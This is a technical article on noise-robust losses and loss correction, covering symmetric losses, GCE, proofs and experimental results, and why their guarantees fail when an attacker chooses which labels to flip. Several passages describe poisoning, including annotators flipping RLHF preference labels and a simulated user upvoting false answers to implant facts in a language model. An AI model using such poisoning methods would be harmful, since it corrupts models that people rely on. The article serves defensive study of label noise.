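# Noise-robust losses and loss correction against deliberately flipped labels

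## Labels, losses and two kinds of wrong label

Noise-robust losses and loss correction are two families of methods for training a classifier on data with some wrong labels. Many of these methods come with proofs that, under stated conditions, training on the faulty labels gives a classifier as accurate as training on correct ones. The conditions almost always require the errors to occur at random, or at rates that depend only on the class of the example. Neither condition holds when someone chooses which labels to corrupt, so a defender can no longer use the proofs to determine how much protection remains.

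Wrong labels are common even without an attacker. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. A large neural network can memorize these labels, fitting its whole training set at any rate of corruption, and it then does badly on new data. The usual remedies for memorization, such as training on randomly altered copies of the training images, reduce the damage but don't eliminate it.

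### Classifiers, losses and risk

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, say a photograph or an email, and returns one of c classes. A neural network does this in two steps. It computes a score z for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_c))

The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. For most questions about wrong labels, only the probability of the example's label in the training data matters. This probability is written u.

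A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. The zero-one loss counts mistakes:

zero-one loss = 0 if the predicted class equals the label, 1 if it does not

Its average is the error rate, which is what most users of a classifier care about. It is a poor guide for training, though. A small change to a network's parameters almost never changes a predicted class, so the loss stays flat and gives no direction for improvement. Trainers therefore use a smooth substitute, most often cross-entropy:

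cross-entropy = −ln u

This loss is about 0.11 at u = 0.9, 0.69 at u = 0.5 and 4.6 at u = 0.01, and it grows without limit as u approaches zero. It is therefore very large when an example's label is wrong and the classifier confidently predicts the correct class.

Risk is the expected loss on a fresh example:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)]

Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody knows the distribution the examples come from. Training minimizes the average over the n examples at hand instead, which is the empirical risk:

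(1/n) · Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the usual justification for choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss. If the sample is large and the draws are independent, the average loss is close to the expected loss for every candidate classifier at once, so the candidate with the lowest average is nearly the best available.

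When some labels are wrong, there are two kinds of risk. Clean risk is the expected loss against the correct labels, and noisy risk is the expected loss against the labels as given. (Diochnos uses "risk" only for clean risk and calls noisy risk the disagreement rate.) The trainer wants low clean risk but can minimize only noisy risk. Whether the same classifier minimizes both depends on the loss and on where the wrong labels are.

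### From coin tosses to chosen examples

A label flip replaces the correct label of a training example with a wrong one and leaves the input unchanged. Theorists have described many ways flips can arise, which can be roughly ordered by how much freedom they give an attacker, from none to a great deal.

Symmetric noise is the simplest kind. Each label flips with the same probability τ, and each of the other c − 1 classes replaces it with probability τ/(c − 1). With two classes, this is the random classification noise that Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988.

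Under class-conditional noise, the probability of a flip depends only on the true class. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people mistake for a cat more often than for a fish. The transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each true class. With two classes there are two flip rates, and theorists usually require them to sum to less than one, which still allows one of them to exceed one half. Diochnos points out that this can happen when the labels come from an earlier model that is systematically biased against one class.

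Instance-dependent noise lets the flip rate vary with the input, so that blurry photographs, for example, can be mislabeled more often than sharp ones. The best-known version, Massart noise, requires the flip rate η(x) to stay at or below some bound η_b < 1/2 for every input x, so the correct label is always more likely than the wrong one. A looser model, Tsybakov noise, allows rates arbitrarily close to one half as long as few inputs have them.

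Malicious classification noise introduces an adversary. For each example, a coin comes up heads with probability η < 1/2. If it comes up tails, the label is correct. If it comes up heads, the adversary chooses either label and may base the choice on everything that came before. Massart noise at the same rate η is a special case, because an adversary who gives the wrong label for input x with probability η(x)/η when the coin comes up heads produces a wrong label with probability exactly η(x) overall.

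Malicious classification noise is milder than its name suggests. Diochnos notes that a sample with this noise usually has fewer wrong labels than one with random noise at the same rate, because the adversary can choose not to flip a label. Sloan proved that a learner who minimizes mistakes on the training labels needs no more examples against this adversary than against random noise, provided the true rule is among a finite set of candidates.

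The strongest attacker also chooses which examples to relabel. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) defines the label-only form, in which an adversary with budget η selects ηn of the n examples, rounded down, and gives each any label. Here η is the flip budget b, the largest share of the training labels that the attacker can change. Label changes of this kind are placed flips, and anyone who makes them to damage or steer the trained model is a strategic flipper.

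Diochnos draws the line between noise and poisoning just below this last rung. A poisoner chooses which examples to tamper with, whereas under noise chance determines which ones an adversary can tamper with. A poisoner also has a budget from the start and can use it where it does the most harm, while an adversary under noise has to take opportunities as they arise. Malice alone doesn't make an attack poisoning, since malicious classification noise still counts as noise by this definition.

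Other papers use these terms differently. Learning theorists call the top rung "nasty classification noise", and Song and colleagues count labels from a deliberate attack as noisy labels. A claim of robustness to "label noise" may therefore cover the whole ladder or only its lowest rung.

In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared two adversaries that may rewrite whole examples, inputs included. One corrupts a random subset of the data, and the other corrupts a subset it chooses. If the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, choosing the subset helps the adversary little. An efficient method that reaches error ε against random locations at rate η can be converted into one that reaches roughly ε(1 − η) + η against chosen locations. If the distribution is fixed, choosing the subset can help the adversary far more. Assuming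 that one-way functions, a basic ingredient of cryptography, exist, then for any ratio r, however large, there are problems that an efficient algorithm can learn with random locations at rate η, while no efficient algorithm gets even 51% accuracy with chosen locations at rate η/r. These theorems concern whether any efficient algorithm can succeed. They don't establish how well a particular loss will do, which can be much worse than the best algorithm.

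### Who would flip labels on purpose

The clearest documented case of deliberate mislabeling is in spam filtering. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own emails to Gmail as "not spam". Each report put a wrong label on a message the attacker had selected. Google counted at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

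Paid annotators are another possibility. Much of the data for adjusting language models consists of comparisons: a person reads two answers and marks the better one, and that mark is the label. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an annotator who can change the mark, but not the texts, as "arguably the most realistic scenario" for an attack on such data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) assumes the same restriction, and notes that work on noisy preferences has typically assumed random corruption and not an attacker who selects the comparisons. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on such comparisons.)

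Evidence that attackers have infiltrated an annotation workforce is thinner. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), on image generators, acknowledges that an adversary's access to the crowd workers is a premise of its threat model and "not a verifiable fact". *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models and that several lost their jobs for having AI do the work. This is corner-cutting rather than sabotage, and any wrong labels it produces fall wherever the AI happens to err, which puts them on the lower rungs.

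An attacker does not need a job to contribute to a public dataset. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as points of entry for poisoned data. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Ordinary users also have some influence when a company trains on their votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) implanted invented facts in a language model by simulating a user who wrote prompts and upvoted the false answers. Such a user does more than flip labels, since the prompts are part of the attack.

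Some people with a stake in the model's judgments may also mislabel data without thinking of themselves as attackers. An annotator with strong political views, for example, may always mark the answer that suits those views as the better one. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that with an existing method for combining several annotators' preferences, a single annotator who misreports can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. This is a worst case, in which that annotator disagrees strongly with everyone else and exaggerates a preference on a feature that matters to nobody.

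The number of labels these attackers need to flip depends on their goal. Some want to make the classifier too inaccurate to use. NIST calls this availability poisoning and warns that it may require flipping labels on a large percentage of the data. It also tends to be easy to notice, because accuracy drops on any decent test set. Others want the model to make a particular mistake, such as letting one sender's mail through or rejecting one applicant. A few flips near the target can be enough for an attacker who controls labels, and overall accuracy may hardly change. NIST describes targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against. Subpopulation attacks fall between these two types. The attacker wants every member of a recognizable group misclassified and needs a number of corrupted examples proportional to the group's size.

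### Ten groups of a hundred

A small example lets us count the difference between random and placed flips. The training set has two classes, A and B, and 1,000 examples in ten groups of 100. The true class is A for every example in groups 1 to 5 and B for every example in groups 6 to 10. The classifier cannot distinguish examples within a group, so it makes one prediction per group. Sixty of the labels are wrong, so the flip budget is b = 6%.

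Suppose first that the 60 wrong labels fall at random. Each group then has about 6 wrong labels and 94 correct ones, and the number of wrong labels per group has a standard deviation of about 2.3. For wrong labels to outnumber correct ones, a group would have to receive at least 51, about twenty standard deviations above the average.

If an attacker places all 60 flips in group 1, that group has 60 labels of B and 40 of A, and the other nine groups have no flipped labels. Any classifier that predicts each group's majority label then gets group 1 wrong, which is a tenth of all inputs. The attacker needs only 51 flips to do this, but would need 102 to do it to two groups.

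The ratio here, a little over half a flip for every example the classifier gets wrong, also appears when Diochnos works out the same attack for strings of bits, with classifiers whose answer depends only on how many ones a string contains. All strings with the same count form a group. An attacker who wants an error rate of ε picks groups that together cover about that share of the inputs and flips just over half of the labels in each. If the strings are long and the sample is large, a budget slightly above ε/2 is enough to give every classifier that minimizes the zero-one loss on the poisoned labels a clean risk of at least ε.

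Each rung of the ladder can produce 60 wrong labels in the ten groups. The table gives average counts for one version of each.

| How the labels go wrong | Group 1 | Groups 2–5 together | Groups 6–10 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise, 6% | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Class-conditional noise, 12% on class A | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Massart noise, 48% in group 1 and 3% in groups 2–5 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| Malicious classification noise, 6% coin, every opening used | 6 | 24 | 30 |
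| Placed flips, b = 6% | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The malicious adversary could copy the Massart row with a 48% coin, but no coin below one half gives the wrong label a majority in group 1 on average. In a group of only 100, a 48% coin still gives the wrong label a majority by chance about three times in ten, and that probability shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Placed flips guarantee the majority. They are also hard to spot from totals by class, because 60 of the 500 examples in class A have the wrong label, or 12%, exactly as in the class-conditional row.

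## Symmetric losses and why random flips cancel

Suppose again that the 60 flips in the ten-group example fall at random. Measured against the given labels, a perfect classifier appears to make 60 mistakes on average, one that gets a single group wrong 148, and one that gets everything wrong 940. Each count is 60 plus 0.88 times the true number of mistakes. Random flips therefore change the classifiers' scores but not their ranking, so the classifier with the fewest apparent mistakes is still the best.

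Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, gave the general version for two classes. Under symmetric noise at rate η, the zero-one loss satisfies

noisy risk = η + (1 − 2η) · clean risk

They called a loss noise-tolerant if minimizing its risk on noisy labels gives a classifier that is as accurate on correct labels as one trained by minimizing its risk on clean labels. By the formula, zero-one loss is noise-tolerant whenever η is below one half.

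The usual training losses don't have this property, as Manwani and Sastry showed with three points on a line. The points at 5 and 10 belong to one class, the point at 11 belongs to the other, and the classifier is a threshold on the line. With correct labels, minimizing cross-entropy puts the threshold at 10.51, which classifies all three points correctly. If each label flips with probability 30%, the threshold moves to 9.86, which puts the point at 10 on the wrong side. The hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs) and the exponential loss of boosting also fail on these three points.

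The trouble comes mainly from the point at 5. When its label is correct, its loss is almost zero and hardly changes as the threshold moves, but when its label is wrong, its loss is large and drops steadily as the threshold moves towards 5. The wrong label therefore has more influence on the threshold than the correct one, even though it is less likely. For flips to cancel, wrong and correct labels on the same point must pull the threshold equally hard in opposite directions.

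### The symmetry condition

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, turned this into a condition on the loss. With two classes, the loss on one label plus the loss on the other must be a constant, whatever the classifier predicts. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the condition to k classes:

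L(f(x), 1) + L(f(x), 2) + … + L(f(x), k) = C, for every input x and every classifier f

A loss that meets the condition is called symmetric, and the table shows whether each of six losses meets it. In the two-class rows, z is the classifier's score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so a positive z means a correct prediction. β sets how steep the loss is. In the squared-error row, S is the sum of the squared probabilities.

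| Loss | Value on the given label | Sum over all labels | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0 if correct, 1 if not | k − 1 | Yes |
| MAE | 2(1 − u) | 2k − 2 | Yes |
| Sigmoid (two classes) | 1/(1 + exp(βz)) | 1 | Yes |
| Ramp (two classes) | 1 − βz, cut off at 0 and 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Squared error | S + 1 − 2u | kS + k − 2 | No |
| Cross-entropy | −ln u | at least k ln k, no upper limit | No |

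Zero-one loss is symmetric because any prediction matches one label and misses the other k − 1, so the sum of its values over all labels is constant. MAE is symmetric because the predicted probabilities sum to one. The sigmoid and ramp losses are smoothed versions of zero-one loss in which any decrease in the loss on one label is matched by an equal increase on the other. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With two classes, its sum is 1.39 for a 50–50 prediction and 4.62 for a 99–1 prediction. Squared error is not symmetric either, but its sum always lies between k − 1 and 2k − 2.

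A symmetric loss is not necessarily useful, since a loss that is always zero is also symmetric (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*). In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) showed that the symmetric two-class losses that lead to accurate classifiers are those that can go lower on correct predictions than on wrong ones. They also found that minimizing a symmetric loss does not recover the class probabilities. For example, in a group with 94 labels of A and 6 of B, MAE is lowest when the classifier gives A a probability of 1, while cross-entropy is lowest at 0.94.

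A loss can also tolerate symmetric noise without being symmetric. Manwani and Sastry proved that squared error does so for linear classifiers, because the noise only shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − 2η and doesn't change any predicted class. More recent papers study weaker conditions. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls the symmetry condition overly strict and derives error bounds for losses that nearly satisfy it. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reviews asymmetric losses, a broader family that includes the symmetric ones and tolerates noise when clean labels dominate.

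### The proof, line by line

Theorem 1 of Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry covers symmetric noise: a symmetric loss is noise-tolerant at any flip rate η below (k − 1)/k. The proof starts with one example whose correct label is y. The example keeps that label with probability 1 − η and gets each of the k − 1 wrong labels with probability η/(k − 1), so its expected loss is

(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) · (sum of L(f(x), i) over the wrong labels i)

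By the symmetry condition, the losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this leaves only the loss on the correct label:

(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(k − 1) · (C − L(f(x), y))

Collecting terms and averaging over all examples gives

noisy risk = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · clean risk

The first term is the same for every classifier. The multiplier on the clean risk is positive as long as η is below (k − 1)/k, so classifiers rank in the same order under noisy risk as under clean risk, and the minimizer is the same. The argument requires η to be the same for every example, because otherwise the multiplier could not be factored out of the average.

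The multiplier measures how much of the difference between two classifiers is still visible after the flips.

| Flip rate η | Multiplier, k = 2 | Multiplier, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| 80% | −0.60 | 0.11 |
| 90% | −0.80 | 0 |

With two classes the limit is 50%, and with ten classes it is 90%. A method can tolerate 80% wrong labels with ten classes because the correct label is still the most common, with a probability of 20% against 8.9% for each wrong label. Past the limit the multiplier is negative, and minimizing the noisy risk picks the worst classifier.

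Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe the same noise in a way that makes the cancellation easier to see. Suppose that, with probability p = ηk/(k − 1), a label drawn evenly from all k classes replaces the original one. The draw sometimes gives the correct label, so the overall flip rate is exactly η. Under a symmetric loss, an example with an evenly drawn label has the same expected loss, C/k, for every prediction, so it has no effect on which classifier has the lowest expected loss. In the ten-group example, p is 12%. The 60 random flips are equivalent to giving 120 examples coin-toss labels, half of them correct by chance, and leaving the other 880 unchanged, which gives the multiplier of 0.88.

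Under cross-entropy, the coin-toss examples push the classifier towards less confident predictions, because their expected loss is lowest when it gives all classes equal probability. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that every loss is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label. Subtracting a loss's average over all labels removes the second part, leaving a symmetric loss.

Theorem 1 holds for any distribution of inputs and any family of classifiers, and the trainer doesn't need to know η. But it concerns expected loss, and a trainer has only a sample. For classifier families of limited complexity (finite VC dimension), Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry showed that noise makes sampling error worse. If the sample is large enough to find a classifier whose error rate on noisy labels exceeds the best by at most ε, its error rate on correct labels exceeds the best by at most ε divided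 by the multiplier. With ten classes and 80% noise, that limit is 9ε.

### Flip rates that vary

Theorem 2 lets the flip rate η_x vary with the input. It again requires a symmetric loss, along with three further conditions. At every input, a flipped label must be equally likely to land on each wrong class, and η_x must be below (k − 1)/k. The best clean risk must also be zero, meaning that some classifier in the family has zero loss on correct labels.

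The proof follows the same steps, but the multiplier 1 − η_x·k/(k − 1) now stays inside the average as a weight on each example. All the weights are positive, so a classifier with zero loss on every example still has the lowest weighted total. If no such classifier exists, choosing one means accepting errors on some examples to avoid errors on others, and the weights can change which classifier has the lowest total.

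Manwani and Sastry had already built a case where this happens. Their sixteen points have a curved boundary between the classes, but the classifier must be a straight line. The best line gets two points wrong. They then flipped the label of one of those two points with probability 12.5% and the labels of three other points with probability 40%, so every flip rate was below one half. Another line gets the point with the 12.5% flip rate right but the three with the 40% rate wrong, for four errors in total. The single point has a weight of 0.75 and the three have weights of 0.2 each, or 0.6 together, so the line with four errors has a lower noisy risk than the line with two.

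For a best clean risk of ρ > 0, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry proved a weaker bound. If η_max is the highest flip rate at any input, the classifier that minimizes noisy risk satisfies

clean risk ≤ ρ / (1 − η_max·k/(k − 1))

The bound is 5ρ with two classes and a highest rate of 40%, and 3ρ with ten classes and a highest rate of 60%. For the Massart row of the ten-group table, where one group has a rate of 48%, it is 25ρ. Since an error rate can't exceed one, the 25ρ bound gives no information once the best classifier errs on 4% of inputs.

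For zero-one loss, the zero-risk condition requires only that some classifier in the family separates the classes perfectly. Manwani and Sastry suggested treating the most likely class at each input as the correct one, so that any real ambiguity counts as noise. The condition then holds whenever the family contains the best possible classifier. It is harder to meet with smooth losses. The sigmoid loss is never exactly zero, and neither is MAE with softmax outputs, because softmax probabilities never reach 1. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry showed that for two separable classes, the sigmoid and ramp losses still tolerate varying flip rates below one half if β is large enough.

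Theorem 3 covers class-conditional noise, where the wrong classes need not be equally likely. Within each true class, the correct label must be more likely than any single wrong label. The loss must be symmetric and lie between 0 and C/(k − 1), which holds for MAE and zero-one loss. The best clean risk must again be zero. Write η_y for the total flip rate of class y and r_yi for the probability that an example of class y gets the label i. This time the proof uses symmetry to eliminate the loss on the correct label:

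noisy risk = constant − E[sum over wrong labels i of (1 − η_y − r_yi) · L(f(x), i)]

Every bracket is positive, so a lower noisy risk requires higher losses on the wrong labels. A classifier with zero loss on the correct label already has the largest possible loss, C/(k − 1), on each wrong label, so no other classifier can have a lower noisy risk.

With two classes, Theorem 3 requires both flip rates to be below one half, which is stricter than the usual requirement that they sum to less than one. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry had shown that the weaker requirement is enough, even with non-zero clean risk, if the trainer knows the rates and multiplies the loss on examples labeled B by (1 − η_A + η_B)/(1 − η_B + η_A). In the class-conditional row of the ten-group table, where η_A is 12% and η_B is zero, this factor is 0.79. Applying it gives all ten groups the same multiplier, also 0.79, so the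 argument of Theorem 1 applies again.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that a trainer who aims for a low balanced error rate, the average of the error rates in the two classes, does not need to know or estimate the noise rates. With a symmetric loss, class-conditional noise only multiplies the balanced risk by a positive factor (0.89 in the same row) and adds a constant. The clean risk does not have to be zero.

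### What the experiments found

The early tests used small models. Manwani and Sastry trained linear classifiers on the Iris flower data with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The flips cut an SVM's accuracy from 98.7% to 83.7%, while a classifier found by a specialized search for the lowest zero-one loss fell from 97.5% to 97.1%. On artificial data with unevenly spread classes, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry found that 10% noise cut an SVM's accuracy to 77.8%, while classifiers trained with the sigmoid and ramp losses kept at least 96% accuracy at 40% noise. The difference was smaller on real breast cancer data, where 40% noise left the SVM at 88.8% and the ramp loss classifier at 93.2%.

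In 2017, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry moved on to neural networks, using two image datasets and four text datasets. They flipped training labels symmetrically at rates of 30% and 60% (15% and 30% for the two-class IMDB reviews) and tested on clean labels. The table gives average accuracy over six runs, first with clean training labels and then at the higher noise rate.

| Dataset (classes) | Cross-entropy | Squared error | MAE |
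|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | 99.4% → 58.9% | 99.2% → 97.7% | 99.2% → 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 78.1% → 30.8% | 80.7% → 52.6% | 78.1% → 53.3% |
| RCV1 news (50) | 91.3% → 79.1% | 90.1% → 86.8% | 87.3% → 86.4% |
| Reuters newswire (46) | 78.4% → 46.7% | 79.2% → 40.8% | 80.8% → 63.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 80.1% → 64.4% | 80.0% → 63.5% | 78.9% → 73.2% |
| IMDB reviews (2) | 88.1% → 64.7% | 88.2% → 65.1% | 88.1% → 73.5% |

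MAE lost less accuracy than cross-entropy on every dataset. Ghosh and his co-authors ranked squared error between the two, but it did slightly worse than cross-entropy on Reuters and 20 Newsgroups. They also tested class-conditional noise, using random flip rates that kept the correct label the most likely. MAE did best on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where squared error was about one point ahead.

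The gap persists in newer tests with symmetric noise. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, and at 60% noise MAE reached 77.3% accuracy and cross-entropy 51.9%. Under 40% class-conditional noise that followed the similarity between classes, however, MAE fell to 58.7% and cross-entropy only to 75.4%, even though the correct label was still the most likely in each class. That result doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which applies to the exact minimizer of the noisy risk and requires the best clean risk to be zero. Training in practice guarantees neither condition, and MAE is known to train slowly.

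### Plain training also survives symmetric noise, in theory

With unlimited data, symmetric noise does not require a special loss, despite cross-entropy's poor results. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that suitable networks trained on the noisy labels with no countermeasure approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows. The limit on the flip rate is again (k − 1)/k.

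Their proof, which extends a two-class result that Lugosi published in 1992, looks at probabilities instead of losses. Let p_j be the probability that the correct class of an input is j, and q_j the probability that its given label is j. Under symmetric noise,

q_j = η/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) · p_j

The multiplier comes from Theorem 1. As long as it is positive, the class with the highest p_j also has the highest q_j. With ten classes and 60% noise, for example, a photograph that certainly shows a cat has the label "cat" with probability 40% and each other label with probability 6.7%. A network that learns the noisy probabilities accurately is underconfident, but it still picks the right class. Priebe and colleagues relied on earlier proofs that certain networks learn such probabilities given enough data. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell slowly until the flip rate approached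 90%.

Cross-entropy failed at 30% noise on the three points on a line because a single threshold can't match the noisy probabilities at all three. If the classifier had a separate score for each point, it would learn 70% for the correct class every time and get all three right. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved that, for two classes and with no restriction on the classifier, any loss that leads to the best classifier on clean data also tolerates symmetric noise. They also proved that noisy risk ranks all classifiers, including randomized ones, in the same order as clean risk only if the loss is symmetric. A symmetric loss therefore matters most when the family of classifiers is limited, and linear classifiers are the standard case.

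Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, determined exactly which kinds of noise leave the best classifier unchanged when any classifier is allowed. If the classes are perfectly separable, the correct label must be the most likely label at every input. For the result to hold for every problem, the wrong classes must also be equally likely at each input, although the flip rate may vary between inputs. Class-conditional noise usually breaks this second requirement. For two classes with flip rates of 12% and zero, the formula that Priebe and colleagues cite from Lugosi gives plain training an error 1.32 times the best possible, even with unlimited data.

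Real networks often fall short of these results because they memorize. In an experiment in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), a network fitted noisy labels on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. More noise increased test error, and enlarging the training set did not remove the extra error. Memorization also undermines the guarantee for symmetric losses. In the ten-group example, flips cancel because a single prediction has to fit 94 correct labels and 6 wrong ones. A network that can make a separate prediction for every training example can bring MAE close to zero on all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones. Theorem 1 can't explain why MAE resists memorization in practice. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute this resistance to small gradients on examples that the network currently gets wrong, which also make MAE slow to train.

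A trainer can prevent memorization without changing the loss. Zhu and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression, which is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, to image features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. They tested it on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators. On the worst set of labels, 40% of which are wrong, the classifier reached 95.7% accuracy. The best robust loss in the comparison by Lemire Paquin and colleagues reached 81.3% on the same labels. Much of that gap is due to the pretrained features, since Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained their networks from scratch.

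## Losses between cross-entropy and mean absolute error

MAE resists wrong labels and trains slowly for the same reason, and both follow from its gradient. Each training step moves the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss, so an example influences the network in proportion to its own gradient. If ∇u is the gradient of the probability on the given label, then

gradient of cross-entropy = −(1/u) · ∇u

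gradient of MAE = −2 · ∇u

The factor 1/u is large when the network assigns the given label a low probability. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, noted that this emphasis suits clean data, where the unlikely labels belong to examples the network still has to learn. When some labels are wrong, the same emphasis leads the network to fit them. MAE weights every example equally.

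But ∇u is itself small when u is small. In a softmax network, raising the score of the given label raises u at the rate u(1 − u), so the two losses push that score upwards with these strengths:

cross-entropy: 1 − u

MAE: 2u(1 − u)

A new network with 100 classes starts with u near 0.01 on every example, where cross-entropy pushes with strength 0.99 and MAE with 0.02. Under MAE, an example at u = 0.5 pushes 25 times as hard as one at u = 0.01. A higher learning rate doesn't remove this imbalance because it multiplies every push equally. In *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) multiplied MAE by various constants on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with 60% symmetric noise, but it still failed to converge.

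MAE performs poorly even when the labels are correct. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained on clean CIFAR-100, MAE's best accuracy in 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) was 38.3%, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs.

### Generalized cross-entropy

Their remedy was a loss with a dial, generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

GCE = (1 − u^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

As q goes to 0 this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half of MAE. Its gradient is

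−u^(q−1) · ∇u = u^q · [−(1/u) · ∇u]

The part in square brackets is the gradient of cross-entropy, so GCE multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by u^q. The table gives this weight.

| Probability on the given label, u | q = 0 (cross-entropy) | q = 0.7 | q = 1 (half of MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

At q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in their main experiments, an example whose label the network gives a 1% probability has 4% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. This limits the effect of a wrong label, but it is still four times the influence the example would have at q = 1, so the network can still learn from examples it gets wrong.

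The prediction that minimizes GCE also lies between those that minimize the other two losses. For the group with 94 labels of A and 6 of B, the best probability for A is 0.94 under cross-entropy, 0.9999 under GCE with q = 0.7, and 1 under MAE. In general, the best probabilities under GCE are the label shares raised to the power 1/(1 − q) and rescaled to sum to one. With ten classes and 60% symmetric noise, the correct label has a share of only 40%, but the best prediction at q = 0.7 gives the correct class a probability of about 98%.

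GCE does not meet the symmetry condition for q below 1, but it comes close enough for a weaker guarantee. Its sum over all c labels always lies between (c − c^(1−q))/q and (c − 1)/q. From this, Zhang and Sabuncu derived a bound for symmetric noise at a flip rate η below (c − 1)/c. If a classifier minimizes the noisy GCE risk, its clean GCE risk exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

η(c^(1−q) − 1) / (q(c − 1 − ηc))

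At q = 1 the bound is zero, which gives the theorem for symmetric losses. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.04 at 20% noise, 0.28 at 60% and 1.14 at 80%. The GCE loss on a single example cannot exceed 1/q, which is 1.43 here, so the bound gives very little information at 80% noise.

A truncated version ignores unlikely labels altogether. When u is at or below a threshold k, the loss is constant at (1 − k^q)/q, so the example has no gradient. Zhang and Sabuncu set k = 0.5. An untrained network gives almost every label a probability below 0.5, so using the truncated loss from the start would exclude most of the data. They therefore trained on all examples for the first 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100, then re-selected the training set every ten epochs, keeping the examples whose given label had a probability of at least 0.5.

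They tested three kinds of noise on image data. The first was symmetric noise at 20% to 80%. The second was class-conditional noise at 10% to 40%, which on CIFAR-10 changed truck labels to automobile, bird to airplane and deer to horse, and swapped cat and dog. The third was open-set noise, where CIFAR-100 photographs had random CIFAR-10 labels. The table shows some of their accuracies on clean test labels, each taken at the epoch that did best on held-out noisy data.

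| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | CIFAR-10, class-conditional 40% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, class-conditional 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 53.8% | 80.1% | 48.2% | 42.7% |
| MAE | 67.0% | 38.6% | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 87.1% | 64.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Truncated GCE | 87.6% | 67.9% | 82.3% | 62.6% | 47.7% |

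GCE clearly beat both cross-entropy and mean absolute error under symmetric noise. Under class-conditional noise the gains were smaller, and on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise plain GCE did worse than cross-entropy. Training with the true flip rates, which a defender rarely knows, gave 88.1% and 70.8% accuracy in the two class-conditional columns.

MAE's results vary widely between experiments. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 64.2% accuracy here, while Lemire Paquin and colleagues reached 77.3% with it on a smaller network. A poor score with MAE usually means that the network failed to train, rather than that the wrong labels harmed it.

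### Mixtures and normalized losses

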